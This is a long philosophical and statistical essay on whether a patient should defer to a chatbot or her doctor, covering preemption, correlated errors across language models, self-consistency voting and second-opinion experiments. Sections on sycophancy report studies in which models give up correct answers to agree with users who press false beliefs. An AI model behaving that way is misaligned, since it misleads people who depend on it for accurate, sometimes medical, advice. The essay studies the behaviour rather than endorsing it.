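When a patient's doctor disagrees with the chatbot, she has to decide whose verdict to act on. She faces a similar decision if she has her own reason to doubt the chatbot's verdict that she can stop her medicine over two weeks. Philosophers have mostly argued about this second case, in which a layperson's own reasons conflict with an epistemic authority's verdict. Some hold that the verdict should replace her reasons, and others that she should weigh them together.

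### Replacing one's own reasons

The first view, preemption, comes from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, who adapted it from Joseph Raz's work on political authority. Lackey (2018) rejects the view in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* but explains it with Zagzebski's example of a driver at a red light. A driver who accepts the law's authority does not weigh it against her hurry or add her fear of a fine to it, though she still has both reasons. A patient who treated the chatbot as an authority would likewise believe its verdict without weighing it against, for example, the memory of a friend who stopped the same tablets and fell ill. Zagzebski thinks this is justified if the patient conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working it out herself.

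The main argument for preemption concerns track records. Raz imagines someone who knows that an authority is right more often than he is. He first makes up his own mind, then gives the authority's answer some extra weight. He errs only as often as the authority when the extra weight leads him to adopt its answer, but as often as before when it doesn't, so he would do better to adopt the authority's answer every time. Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time. Rats always bet on green, so they are right 75% of the time. People tend to bet on green about 75% of the time, and if they do so at random, they are right only 62.5% of the time.

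Lackey replies that this does not establish preemption, because someone who kept her own reasons but always let the authority's verdict outweigh them would have the same record. Lackey also thinks people can improve on that record by following the authority except when they are certain it is wrong.

Whether that exception helps depends on how often the person is right when she feels certain. On yes-or-no questions, she gains by overruling the authority only if she is right more than half the times she does it, and a layperson who never learns the correct answers cannot tell whether she is.

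A wrong answer can feel certain to almost everyone. Grundmann mentions the Monty Hall puzzle in *Preemptive Authority*. A game-show contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host then opens another door, which has no car behind it, and offers to let her switch to the remaining one. About 85% of people refuse to switch, though switching raises the chance of winning from one in three to two in three.

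Preemption is harder to defend when the advice is absurd. Zagzebski considers a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life, and says that the patient may stop regarding him as an authority. Lackey objects that the patient can only recognise the advice as absurd by comparing it with what she already believes about pills, which amounts to weighing her own reasons. Grundmann defends preemption but agrees that Zagzebski's reply fails, because if the doctor's verdict has made the patient's medical reasons unusable, she cannot use them to reject him.

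Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, defend a more limited version. They argue that an authority's belief gives a layperson reason to think that someone more competent has already evaluated the evidence she has, so she should stop relying on it directly. Grundmann compares her to someone who sees red widgets and then learns that a red light is shining on them. Their red appearance is no longer evidence that they are red, however vivid it is. If a layperson adds her own evidence to an expert's verdict, her conclusion will differ at least slightly from the expert's, probably because she has counted something twice or weighed it badly.

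Grundmann limits this argument to cases where the layperson has no reason to think that she has evidence the expert lacks, that the expert relied on grounds from outside his field, or that the evidence permits more than one reasonable answer. Even then, the expert's verdict preempts only her reasons that belong to his field. She can still reject a theory that contradicts itself, or a doctor's claim that she feels no pain. She can also reject the 4,000 pills, because she would have heard of such prescriptions if other doctors gave them. Grundmann accepts that a patient cut off from all other medical opinion might rationally believe the doctor, but suggests that with her life at stake she may need to ask more doctors first.

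### Weighing everything together

On the total evidence view, an authority's verdict is one strong reason to weigh with the others. Lackey says people should treat experts as advisers, much as jurors treat expert witnesses. She also warns that someone who has ignored everything except an authority's word will have little to fall back on if they later lose faith in the authority.

In his survey *Epistemic Authority*, Jäger (2022) stresses that authorities do not know everything. He retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route, and took off without giving a reason. Bocheński followed the instructor. Jäger thinks the story suggests that Bocheński had good reasons for his plan and that the instructor had not considered them. Jäger also reports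 Katherine Dormandy's argument that an authority's verdict combined with a good reason of one's own can support a belief better than the verdict alone.

That seems right only if the verdict does not already reflect the reason. Suppose the patient believes she can stop taking her tablets because she once forgot them for three days and felt fine. If she told the chatbot this and it weighed the fact properly, counting it again would make her overconfident. If she never mentioned it, it is new evidence, and Grundmann would let her use it too.

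The two sides are therefore closer in practice than their slogans suggest. Jäger counts Dormandy and himself among the moderate critics, who accept preemption in some circumstances, such as when the layperson is clueless and the authority is known to be highly reliable. Grundmann (2026), in *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking*, aims to respect experts' authority while still letting laypeople scrutinize it. *The Weaknesses of Weak Preemptionism* objects that some of these compromises cannot explain how a layperson could rationally go on disagreeing with an authority.

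Lackey raises another problem that matters more to someone with two advisers. If two authorities give the patient conflicting verdicts, and each verdict replaces her other reasons, she seems to have no reasons left for choosing between them. Grundmann can answer this, because he does not count other experts' opinions among the reasons that a verdict preempts. On either view, then, the patient may weigh the doctor's verdict against the chatbot's when they conflict. But preemption seems to rule out using her own hunch about the drug to choose between them.

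### Lange's four conditions

Lange applies both views to AI and argues for the total evidence view. He thinks the usual objections to preemption are more serious when the authority is an AI. People impressed by an AI's record may assume that it has already considered whatever they know. It shows no hesitation or self-doubt to warn them of a possible mistake. And if it gives a verdict without reasons, people who set their own reasons aside have no reasons left for accepting or rejecting that verdict.

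The last objection applies better to a program that reads scans than to a chatbot, which will produce reasons on request. The first applies very well to chatbots. Preemption makes sense if the authority has already taken the layperson's evidence into account. A doctor can look at the patient's records and examine her, but a chatbot may have only what she typed.

Under Lange's rule, a user should defer to an AI that qualifies as an authority, but should withhold or reconsider that deference if

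- the question lies outside the field in which testing has shown the AI to be reliable,
- there is evidence that the AI is systematically biased or keeps making errors,
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees, or
- the user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

Lange presents this as a total evidence view, but a user who finds none of the four conditions simply defers, so it works more like preemption with exceptions. The exceptions resemble Grundmann's, since both sets cover evidence the authority lacks and disagreement from other authorities.

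The patient would find the first condition hard to apply, because she would need to know what kinds of questions testers had tried on the chatbot and whether hers was one of them. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment (2025)* adds that an expert's authority on a particular question depends on how well founded the expert's belief about it is, as well as on expertise in the field. The second condition requires her to notice a pattern of errors, but in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who never learned the correct answers trusted an adviser that was always wrong about as much as one that was always right.

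She can easily apply half of the third condition because she knows her doctor disagrees. But she may not know whether he is comparably reliable, and Lange does not specify how close in reliability the two must be. Jäger says that being right 80% of the time would not normally make someone an authority for a person who is right 78% of the time, but this leaves open how to treat a wide range of larger gaps.

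The fourth condition is the most useful to her because she can reread her question and see whether she mentioned her other medicines and past illnesses. She may not know which of them matter, but she can give the chatbot the full list and ask again.

Lange concedes that few current AI systems meet his requirements for an authority. His most promising examples include narrow medical-imaging systems that have passed rigorous clinical validation and that let clinicians, who are experts themselves, question odd results. Under Lange's rule, a layperson would most likely have to reconsider the AI's advice because a doctor disagreed with it, but the rule doesn't specify what she should then conclude.

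### One doctor or two against the AI

Suppose the AI is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions like the patient's, her doctor is right on 80%, and their errors are independent. Over 1,000 questions, they will disagree on 260. The AI will be right on 180 of those and the doctor on 80, so the AI is right in 69% of their disagreements. The doctor's dissent should considerably lower the patient's confidence in the AI's answer, but that answer is still more likely to be right.

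This would be true of any two advisers with different accuracy, so a single weaker adviser's verdict alone is never enough reason to overrule a stronger one. The AI gets 900 questions right and the doctor 800. The questions they both get right add equally to the two totals, so the questions only the AI gets right must outnumber those only the doctor gets right by 100. That holds even if their errors are related. If they were both wrong on 60 questions instead of 20, they would disagree on 180, and the AI would be right on 140 of those, or 78%.

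Two weaker advisers can outweigh a stronger one. The table adds a second doctor who is also right 80% of the time and whose errors are independent of the others'.

| Whom the patient has heard from | AI right (of 1,000 questions) | AI wrong (of 1,000 questions) | Chance that the AI is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI only | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| One doctor, who disagrees with the AI | 180 | 80 | 69% |
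| Two doctors, who both disagree with it | 36 | 64 | 36% |
| Two doctors, one on each side | 288 | 32 | 90% |

The odds that the AI is right start at 9 to 1. Each doctor who disagrees with it divides those odds by 4, and each who agrees multiplies them by 4. The patient therefore has to count every doctor she asks. If she keeps asking until two have disagreed with the AI, and one agrees with it along the way, the AI's chance of being right is back at 69%.

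The second doctor must also judge independently. If he repeats the first doctor's answer half the time, the AI is still right in 60% of the cases in which both disagree with it. Grundmann observes that 1,000 laypeople who are each right slightly more than half the time would outweigh an expert who is right 90% of the time, if they all reached the same answer independently. If each were right 51% of the time, 55 of them would be enough. But 55 people who have all heard the same folk wisdom about a drug are far from independent.

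The relevant accuracies are those for the patient's kind of question. Suppose she takes an unusual combination of medicines, and the AI is right on only 68% of questions about such combinations while the doctor is right on 80%. When they disagree, the AI will be right only 35% of the time.

### Facts the AI was not given

A verdict can be reasonable given what the adviser knew and still be wrong for the person who asked. Suppose 1,000 people type the same question about stopping this medicine, and the chatbot tells them all that two weeks is safe. The answer is right for 900 of them. But 120 of the 1,000 have had a seizure and did not mention it, and the schedule is dangerous for 90 of those 120. If the patient is one of the 120, the answer has a 25% chance of being right for her, not 90%.

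If her doctor knows about the seizure and the chatbot does not, they are in effect judging different cases. His verdict may deserve to prevail here even if he would do worse than the chatbot on a written test. Preemption and the total evidence view both permit this, because both allow for evidence that an authority lacks. The patient should tell the chatbot about the seizure and ask again, which may resolve the disagreement. If the chatbot still says that two weeks is safe, the disagreement is more serious, because the missing fact no longer explains it.

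### Reasons that expose an error

The doctor may also point to a mistake that the patient can check. Suppose he tells her that the chatbot's schedule assumes 5-milligram tablets, but hers are 20 milligrams. She can confirm this by reading the packet, without knowing any pharmacology. Once she has, she should not follow the schedule, even if the chatbot is usually the better adviser, because he would have been very unlikely to find such a mistake in a sound schedule.

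A reason she cannot check, such as that the drug leaves the body too slowly for a two-week schedule, may add little to the doctor's verdict. He would probably have given some reason even if he were wrong.

Lackey is more hopeful about explanations. She argues that laypeople who cannot tell which of two experts is more reliable can still tell which one explains things clearly, listens well and takes their concerns seriously. But a chatbot can seem to have all these good qualities and still give a dangerous answer.

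Lackey's point that experts should be able to answer questions is more useful. She describes an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, relying entirely on the word of a competent colleague who gave her no details. The oncologist may know that the diagnosis is correct, but she cannot explain or defend it. Likewise, a doctor who says "keep taking it" only because a colleague said so could not help the patient find the error in the chatbot's schedule.

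### When the cautious answer wins at 69%

Even if no error has come to light, the patient may have good reason to follow the verdict that is less likely to be right. Suppose the chatbot says that stopping is safe, the doctor says that it is dangerous, and stopping is safe in about half of cases like hers. With the same accuracies as before, there is a 69% chance that stopping is safe.

If she keeps taking a medicine she could have stopped, she suffers another month of side effects before she can review the decision. Suppose that stopping when it is dangerous does as much harm as five such months. Over 260 disagreements of this kind, with the chatbot right in 180 and wrong in 80, stopping every time would do the equivalent of 400 months of harm (80 × 5), while continuing every time would do 180. She should therefore keep taking the tablets, even though the chatbot is probably right.

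Given the harm each mistake would do, she should stop only if the chance that stopping is safe exceeds five in six, or 83%. The chatbot's advice alone would put that chance at 90%, but the doctor's disagreement lowers it to well below 83%. A single less accurate adviser can therefore change what she should do, even though he cannot change which answer is more likely to be right. If the doctor agrees with the chatbot, the chance rises to 97%.

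She can therefore follow a simple rule and stop only if both advisers call it safe. She does not need to know which adviser is better, as long as neither is far better than the other. If the chatbot were right more than about 95% of the time and the doctor 80%, she would do better to follow the chatbot even when the doctor disagreed.

Grundmann allows for this kind of caution, noting that a single expert's opinion may justify a belief without justifying acting on it. So the patient can believe that stopping is probably safe and still take tonight's tablet.

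The rule works because she has a cautious option, but some decisions have none. If the side effect that bothers her might be a sign of liver damage, continuing could be as dangerous as stopping. She would then need to compare the two dangers, because neither choice would clearly be the cautious one.

### Suspending judgement or asking a third adviser

Hardwig's advice to suspend belief suits a layperson who cannot rank two disagreeing advisers. Many philosophers would give the advisers themselves the same advice. Lackey sets out the argument that two experts who think they are equally likely to be wrong have no good reason to prefer their own beliefs.

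Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, argues that the public is not equipped to settle disagreements between experts. That is a good reason for the patient not to judge the medical arguments herself. But if she has some idea of how accurate her advisers are, suspending judgement entirely would ignore whether the chance that stopping is safe is 69% or 36%.

A third opinion can improve her decision. Suppose that in each of the 260 disagreements, she asks a second independent doctor who is right 80% of the time, and stops taking the tablets only if he says it is safe. He will say so in 160 cases, and in 16 of them stopping will be dangerous, which does as much harm as 80 months of avoidable side effects. In the other 100 cases she will keep taking the tablets, needlessly in 36, which adds 36 months. The total is 116 months, compared with 180 if she had continued every time without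 asking him. On average, the third opinion is worth about a week of avoidable side effects per disagreement.

The third opinion has this value only because it might change what she does. A second doctor who was right 60% of the time could raise the chance that stopping is safe from 69% to at most 77%, below the 83% she needs. If stopping wrongly were as bad as 20 months of side effects instead of five, she would need a chance of 95%, and even the doctor who is right 80% of the time could raise it only to 90%. In either case she would keep taking the tablets whatever his verdict, so she should ask him to look for a fact or an error that the first two advisers missed.

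## Does another AI system, or the same one asked again, count as an independent source?

The patient may wait weeks to see a second doctor, but she can ask another chatbot, or the first one again, within a minute. Neither is as useful as an independent doctor unless it makes mistakes on different questions from the first chatbot.

### Different systems, same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often more than 350 language models make the same mistakes. Much of their data came from two leaderboards, which publish models' scores on fixed sets of questions. Helm provided 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face provided 349 models' answers to 12,032. For each pair of models, the researchers measured how often both chose the same wrong option when both were wrong.

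Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models picking among them at random would match a third of the time. The average pair matched 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, random picks among the wrong options would match 13% of the time, and the average pair matched 42% of the time.

Even independent sources can match more often than random picking would predict, though. Suppose one wrong option is tempting and attracts 70% of the wrong answers, while the other two attract 15% each. Two students who had never met would then match on about 54% of the questions they both got wrong.

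Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter test. They asked 38 models each question five times. For every pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how strongly the wrong options attract errors, and from this predicted how many errors the pair would share. On average, pairs shared more errors than predicted. The prediction does not account for questions that are hard for every model, which may explain some of the excess.

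A shared mistake misleads the patient whichever explanation is right. She needs to know how often the second chatbot errs when the first one does. The 60% figure does not measure this, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for models acting as judges, which choose the better of two responses. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time on 400 pairs of responses. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth about 1.4 independent judges. (*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher correlation, 0.77, between three models' errors in forecasting.)

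The table applies the correlation of 0.56 to two chatbots that are each right on 920 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions.

| | If their errors are independent | If their errors have a correlation of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions both get wrong | 6 | 48 |
| Errors of the first that the second exposes | 74 of 80 | 32 of 80 |
| Chance that they are right when they agree | 99% | 95% |

The patient could already be 92% confident in the first chatbot's answer. If the second chatbot agrees, that rises to 95%. The second would still disagree with two in five of the first one's errors, which would alert her to them.

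These figures are rough because each judge made only about 32 errors, and they come from judging responses, which is not the same as giving medical advice. Some of the errors may also be mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong on a question, all the models that answer it correctly will appear to make the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random mistakes to the key barely changed the correlation between weaker judges, but mistakes in the key could matter much more for judges that disagree with it only 8% of the time.

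Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, even after accounting for the models' companies and architectures. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.20 among five small downloadable models, but 0.07 between a small model and a leading one. A weaker chatbot may therefore be the more independent second source, but it also makes more mistakes. When Hossain and colleagues combined the five small models with six leading ones, the majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second set of questions, about safety, the larger group did better, 71% to 68%.

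### A vote among 15 models

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models without internet access on 305 four-option questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues do not report the rate expected by chance. If they counted the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, two models picking at random among the three wrong options would score 67% on average, so the figure is not comparable with the 60% on Helm.

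The majority answer of the 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

The 15 models in the study by Manrique and colleagues averaged 74.6%, and their majority vote beat 11 of them, so a person who had to choose a model blindly would do better to take the vote. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, which is true for someone who knows which model is best. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a layperson cannot tell which one.

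### Why the errors coincide

Developers train different language models on overlapping collections of text. If hundreds of websites repeat an outdated schedule for stopping the patient's medicine, several models may learn it. The models may also lack the same fact. Some of the hardest Colombian questions depended on a 2024 court ruling too recent for the models' training data, or on a document that nobody had shown them.

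Shared design also matters, but it explains only part of the agreement between models' wrong answers. On the Hugging Face questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, and about 8 points more often if they had the same architecture. Average models with neither in common still gave the same answer roughly 40% of the time when both were wrong, compared with the 13% expected by chance. Kim and colleagues did not test the effect of training data.

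Models might also share errors because developers use similar training methods to turn them into helpful assistants. Hossain and colleagues tested one such method, GRPO, which rewards a model for its better answers. After this training, the average error correlation among six judges fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. The method alone does not seem to explain why the leading models share so many errors, and the study does not identify what does.

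Chatbots from different companies are not necessarily independent sources. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies were about as correlated with each other as three models from Google were.

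Tieman and Markou looked for a better guide in the text that models produce. They used file compression on pairs of answers to measure how many patterns of wording the answers shared. The pairs of models with the least in common still had excess shared errors, but about half as many as the pairs with the most in common. Similarity of meaning was almost no use as a guide by itself. A developer could use this method to choose a second model, but the patient could not.

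### Asking the same system again

A chatbot composes its answers partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently the next time. Asking several times and taking the most common answer, a technique called self-consistency, removes much of this variation. It cannot remove an error the model makes most of the time, because each new answer has the same chance of being wrong. If a model gets a yes-or-no question wrong 30% of the time, the majority of 11 answers will be wrong only 8% of the time, but if it gets the question wrong 70% of the time, the majority will be wrong 92% of the time.

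Asking a model the same question more times can even reduce accuracy, because some questions mislead a model, just as some mislead a whole panel of advisers. If a model is right 85% of the time on half of a set of yes-or-no questions and 40% of the time on the other half, a single answer is right 62.5% of the time, but the majority of hundreds of answers is right only about 50% of the time. Accuracy rises at first, because the first few repeats mostly correct errors on the easy questions, then falls as later repeats mostly reinforce errors on the hard ones. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites earlier research that observed this pattern and attributed it to the mix of easy and hard questions.

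*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared single answers with votes over 64 answers, using small models and hard science questions. Voting made a right answer less likely on 57% of the questions for one model and 66% for another, according to Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. (A model's overall score can still rise, if voting gains more on the other questions than it loses on these.)

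Giving the model different instructions each time may not help much either. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) assigned a different reasoning strategy to each attempt in a mathematics competition to make the errors less alike, and reports that this failed. Eight attempts whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.6 independent ones under the formula for correlated advisers.

Asking again is still useful if the answers differ. Suppose a chatbot is right 98% of the time on 900 questions, but on another 100 it gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time. Its first answer will be wrong on 108 of the 1,000 questions, or about 11%. If the patient asks every question twice, she will get two different answers about 53 times, and the first will be wrong in half of those cases. When the chatbot repeats its answer, the chance of an error falls only to 9%. Asking twice exposes about 27 of the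 108 errors, whereas an independent source with the same accuracy would expose about 96.

Tan and colleagues (2025), whose study Althoubi describes, found much the same in real models. They asked each question 15 times and tested whether variation in the answers could distinguish wrong answers from right ones. This method ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one 88% of the time when a model's errors varied, but only 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance, when the model gave the same wrong answer every time.

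Many chatbots now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which seems to make them more likely to repeat the same errors. Althoubi tested two models on five sets of questions, changing only whether reasoning was on or off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. On one set of mathematics problems, the larger model's wrong answers matched 49% of the time with reasoning and 30% without it. Several of the differences could be due to chance on their own, but chance is unlikely to make all ten point the same way.

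Reasoning also made the models wrong less often. The share of questions they answered wrongly more than half the time fell from 37% to 14%. A user is therefore better off with reasoning on, but if the answer is wrong, she is less likely to find out by asking again.

### When the answer depends on the asker

If the patient tells the chatbot that she is sure she can stop, its answer may partly repeat her opinion. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes factual sycophancy as giving a user's unsupported claim more weight than it warrants. The chatbot should change its answer when she mentions an earlier seizure, because that is evidence, but it has no such reason to change when she repeats that she feels ready.

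Some early measurements of sycophancy did not separate justified corrections from giving in. SycEval, a 2025 test by Fanous and colleagues, challenged a model's answer with a scripted objection and counted any change of answer as sycophancy. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) criticise it for this in *FIGS*. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) counts changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right, and only the first kind misleads a user.

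*Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) told three models that the user held a false belief. DeepSeek's model, with its reasoning switched off, switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one most often, about 12% of the time. Instructing another model, Qwen, not to be sycophantic raised its share of correct answers by up to 7 percentage points. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), all three models tested gave up more correct answers when users repeated a wrong opinion over several rounds than when users stated it once.

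Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight widely used models in conversations where another AI played a user who pressed for a particular answer over five messages. The models tended to give in, or to become cold and dismissive when told to put accuracy first. The study does not show how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers preferred scenarios in which a model had already failed.

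Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time when the question is neutral, but when its answer would contradict the user, it agrees with the user instead 12% of the time. The patient thinks stopping is as likely to be safe as dangerous, but she tells the chatbot she believes it is safe. If the chatbot agrees, the chance that stopping is safe is 81%, compared with 90% if she had kept her opinion to herself. If she presses until the chatbot would switch to her view half the time, the chance falls to 63%. As with a source that sometimes copies, disagreement remains as informative as it would be from an independent source, so if the chatbot disagrees, the chance that stopping is dangerous is still 90%.

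Consulting a second chatbot does not solve this if she reveals the same hope to it, because two otherwise unrelated systems could both repeat her view. She would learn more by asking each, in a new conversation, whether stopping is safe or dangerous, without saying which answer she wants.

### Stopping at the wanted answer

The patient can also mislead herself by asking until she gets the answer she wants. Suppose stopping is dangerous, and the chatbot wrongly calls it safe in 20% of its answers. If she asks up to five times and quits once she hears "safe", she will get that wrong answer 67% of the time, because the chance of five right answers in a row is 0.8⁵, or 33%. If she presses the chatbot and each attempt raises the chance of a wrong answer by 10 percentage points, from 20% on the first to 60% on the fifth, she will get it 93% of the time.

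She could limit the damage by counting every answer, since one "safe" after four warnings is hardly reassuring. But she may remember, or tell her family, only that the chatbot eventually agreed. Suppose it says "safe" 80% of the time when stopping is safe and 20% of the time when it isn't. If she asked once and got "safe", a 50% chance that stopping is safe would rise to 80%. For a relative who knows only that she got at least one "safe" in five tries, it would rise to just 60%, because she would probably have got one even if stopping were unsafe.

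Asking several chatbots until one gives the answer she wants has the same effect if their errors are independent. If each of five chatbots wrongly answers that stopping is safe 20% of the time, she would get at least one such answer 67% of the time. If they always made the same mistakes, the figure would stay at 20%, however many she asked. Correlated errors make agreement between chatbots less convincing, but they make it harder to find one that gives the answer she wants.

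### Letting an AI decide between sources

When her doctor disagrees with the first chatbot, the patient could ask a second chatbot to decide between them. Suppose each chatbot is right 92% of the time, their errors have a correlation of 0.56, and the doctor, whose errors are independent of theirs, is right 80% of the time. Over 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the doctor and the first chatbot would disagree on 248, and the chatbot would be right on 184 of those, or 74%.

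If the second chatbot judges for itself, it will agree with the first in about 216 of the disagreements, including 38 in which the first is wrong. It will agree with the doctor in only about 32, but he will be right in four out of five of those. If the patient always followed the second chatbot, she would be right in 82% of the disagreements, compared with 74% if she always followed the first. An independent arbiter of the same accuracy would be right in 92%.

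A chatbot overrates another chatbot's work when the two share errors. Kim and colleagues found that using one model's answers to mark other models inflated the scores of less accurate models, because mistakes they shared with the marking model counted as correct.

An arbiter also sees the answers it is judging, and they can influence its judgment. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) ran more than ten million trials on 12 models that anyone can download. They gave the models problems in arithmetic, logic and science, often with a proposed answer. They might, for instance, say that a calculator gives 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the correct answer is 127.

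All nine models tested on arithmetic were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was the mistake they most often made themselves. Google's Gemma-4-31B accepted its own typical mistake 65% of the time and comparable wrong answers 6% of the time. Showing a second chatbot the first one's answer is therefore especially risky if both tend to make the same mistake.

The models also followed a wrong answer more often when the user attributed it to a calculator than when the user gave it as their own belief. Similarly, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models deferred more to wrong claims from higher-status sources. The patient might therefore get a different answer by writing "my specialist says" instead of "someone told me".

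A second message supporting the same answer changed the models' judgement less than the first had, although two independent messages should count equally. The models largely ignored an exact repetition, which is sensible. Kawada and Kellis did not test whether the models would recognise a copied mistake that had been reworded, which the patient might paste in from two websites. The models also gave more weight to the last message, so she could try presenting the two opinions in both orders.

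Kawada and Kellis gave 12 models logic puzzles together with solutions that broke the rules. 11 of the models rejected at least 90% of the bad solutions when they were asked only whether a solution was valid and were allowed to work it out. But all 12 adopted the bad solution at least 93% of the time when they were shown it and asked to solve the puzzle. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B adopted every bad solution when solving the puzzles, even though it had rejected all of them when checking.

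These were fairly small models solving problems with definite answers, and on the science problems most of them did very little work before answering. Gemma-4-31B was an exception, and on some of those problems it adopted fewer wrong answers the longer it worked. A leading chatbot asked for medical advice may do better. Still, the patient can easily take precautions by asking the second chatbot her original question before showing it anyone else's answer, and then asking it separately to look for mistakes in each opinion.

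Someone who knows which chatbot is more accurate may not need an arbiter. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) let one model override another's majority answer on competition mathematics. This could improve the weaker model's results, but the study did not show that it worked better than using the more accurate model alone.

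## Do second opinions reduce over-reliance in experiments?

An independent source that disagrees with the chatbot on most of its errors may still not help the patient, because she might ignore the disagreement or start to distrust the chatbot's good advice as well. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) ran three experiments on how people use a second opinion on an AI's advice. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. An AI model advised them on every review and was right on 15 of the 20. Workers in a pilot study, who had no AI advice, were right 64% of the time.

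### A second opinion on every review

In the first experiment, with 428 people, one group saw only the AI's verdict. Three other groups also saw a verdict from another worker, who had judged the same reviews earlier without seeing the AI's verdicts. The researchers picked these workers so that they agreed with the AI about 77% of the time in one group, 50% in another and 30% in the last.

Seeing a second opinion made people follow the AI less, whether the AI was right or wrong. When the second opinions mostly agreed with the AI, people accepted wrong advice about 12 percentage points less often than people who saw no second opinion, but they also rejected right advice about 6 points more often. Both changes were larger when the second opinions disagreed more with the AI. Accuracy did not change detectably in any group.

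The 12-point drop in following wrong advice did not make up for the 6-point rise in rejecting right advice, because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. Over 20 reviews, the average person gained 0.6 of a correct answer by rejecting more wrong advice and lost 0.9 by rejecting more right advice. If people always reacted this way, second opinions would make them more accurate only when the AI was right less than about two thirds of the time. Lu and colleagues also suggest that second opinions are more likely to do harm the better the AI is.

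The second opinions were also poor. The paper reports how often the other workers agreed with the AI when it was right and when it was wrong. Since each review had only two possible answers, we can use these rates to calculate how accurate those workers were and how reliably their disagreement indicated an AI error.

| Other workers' agreement with the AI | Their own accuracy | AI's errors they challenged (of 5) | AI's right answers they challenged (of 15) | Chance that the AI was right when they disagreed |
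|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 72% | 2.0 | 2.7 | 57% |
| 50% | 52% | 2.7 | 7.3 | 73% |
| 30% | 42% | 3.7 | 10.3 | 74% |

The workers who disagreed with the AI most often were wrong more often than right. When they disagreed with it, the AI was right 74% of the time, almost the same as its overall rate of 75%, so their disagreement was almost no evidence that the AI was wrong. Yet their opinions reduced people's trust in the AI the most. Even when the best workers disagreed with the AI, it was more likely to be right than they were, so someone who could not judge the reviews herself should have followed it every time.

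The participants could read the reviews, but they spent only about 5 to 8 seconds on each one, and a review of nearly 300 words takes about a minute to read. A disagreement might have prompted them to read more closely, but many of them probably used the second opinion as a shortcut instead of reading the whole review.

According to a statistical model in the paper, participants were poor at distinguishing good advice from bad. With no second opinion, a typical participant would follow the AI 87% of the time when it was right and 79% when it was wrong. If one of the best workers disagreed with the AI, those figures fell to 67% and 55%, so disagreement reduced reliance on right advice nearly as much as on wrong advice. If the worker agreed with the AI, the figures were 83% and 71%, slightly lower than with no second opinion, though only the drop for wrong advice was statistically clear.

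Surprisingly, agreement did not raise trust. Lu and colleagues suggest that people may have judged the AI's quality by how much disagreement they saw overall, and then relied on it less in all cases. That would explain why people who had seen the AI challenged on some reviews also trusted it less on others.

The second experiment, with 516 people, reused the verdicts of the workers who agreed with the AI most and least as second opinions. The researchers told half of the people who saw these verdicts that another AI model, trained with a different algorithm, had produced them. Attributing the verdicts to an AI made no detectable difference. Second opinions increased under-reliance in all four groups that saw them and reduced over-reliance in three. In the fourth, where the supposed AI mostly agreed with the first AI, the reduction could be due to chance. Accuracy fell significantly in two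 groups.

A real second chatbot might do better than these relabelled workers. In the example of two leading chatbots whose errors had a correlation of 0.56, the second repeated 60% of the first one's errors, the same share as the best workers here. But it disagreed with only about 3% of the first one's right answers, compared with 18% for those workers, so people who saw its opinions would get far fewer false alarms.

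### When people have to ask

Because so many disagreements were with correct advice, Lu and colleagues tried showing second opinions only to people who wanted them. In their third experiment, with 336 people, some participants could press a button to see another worker's verdict. About a third of those with the button used it at least once, 31 people in one group and 44 in the other.

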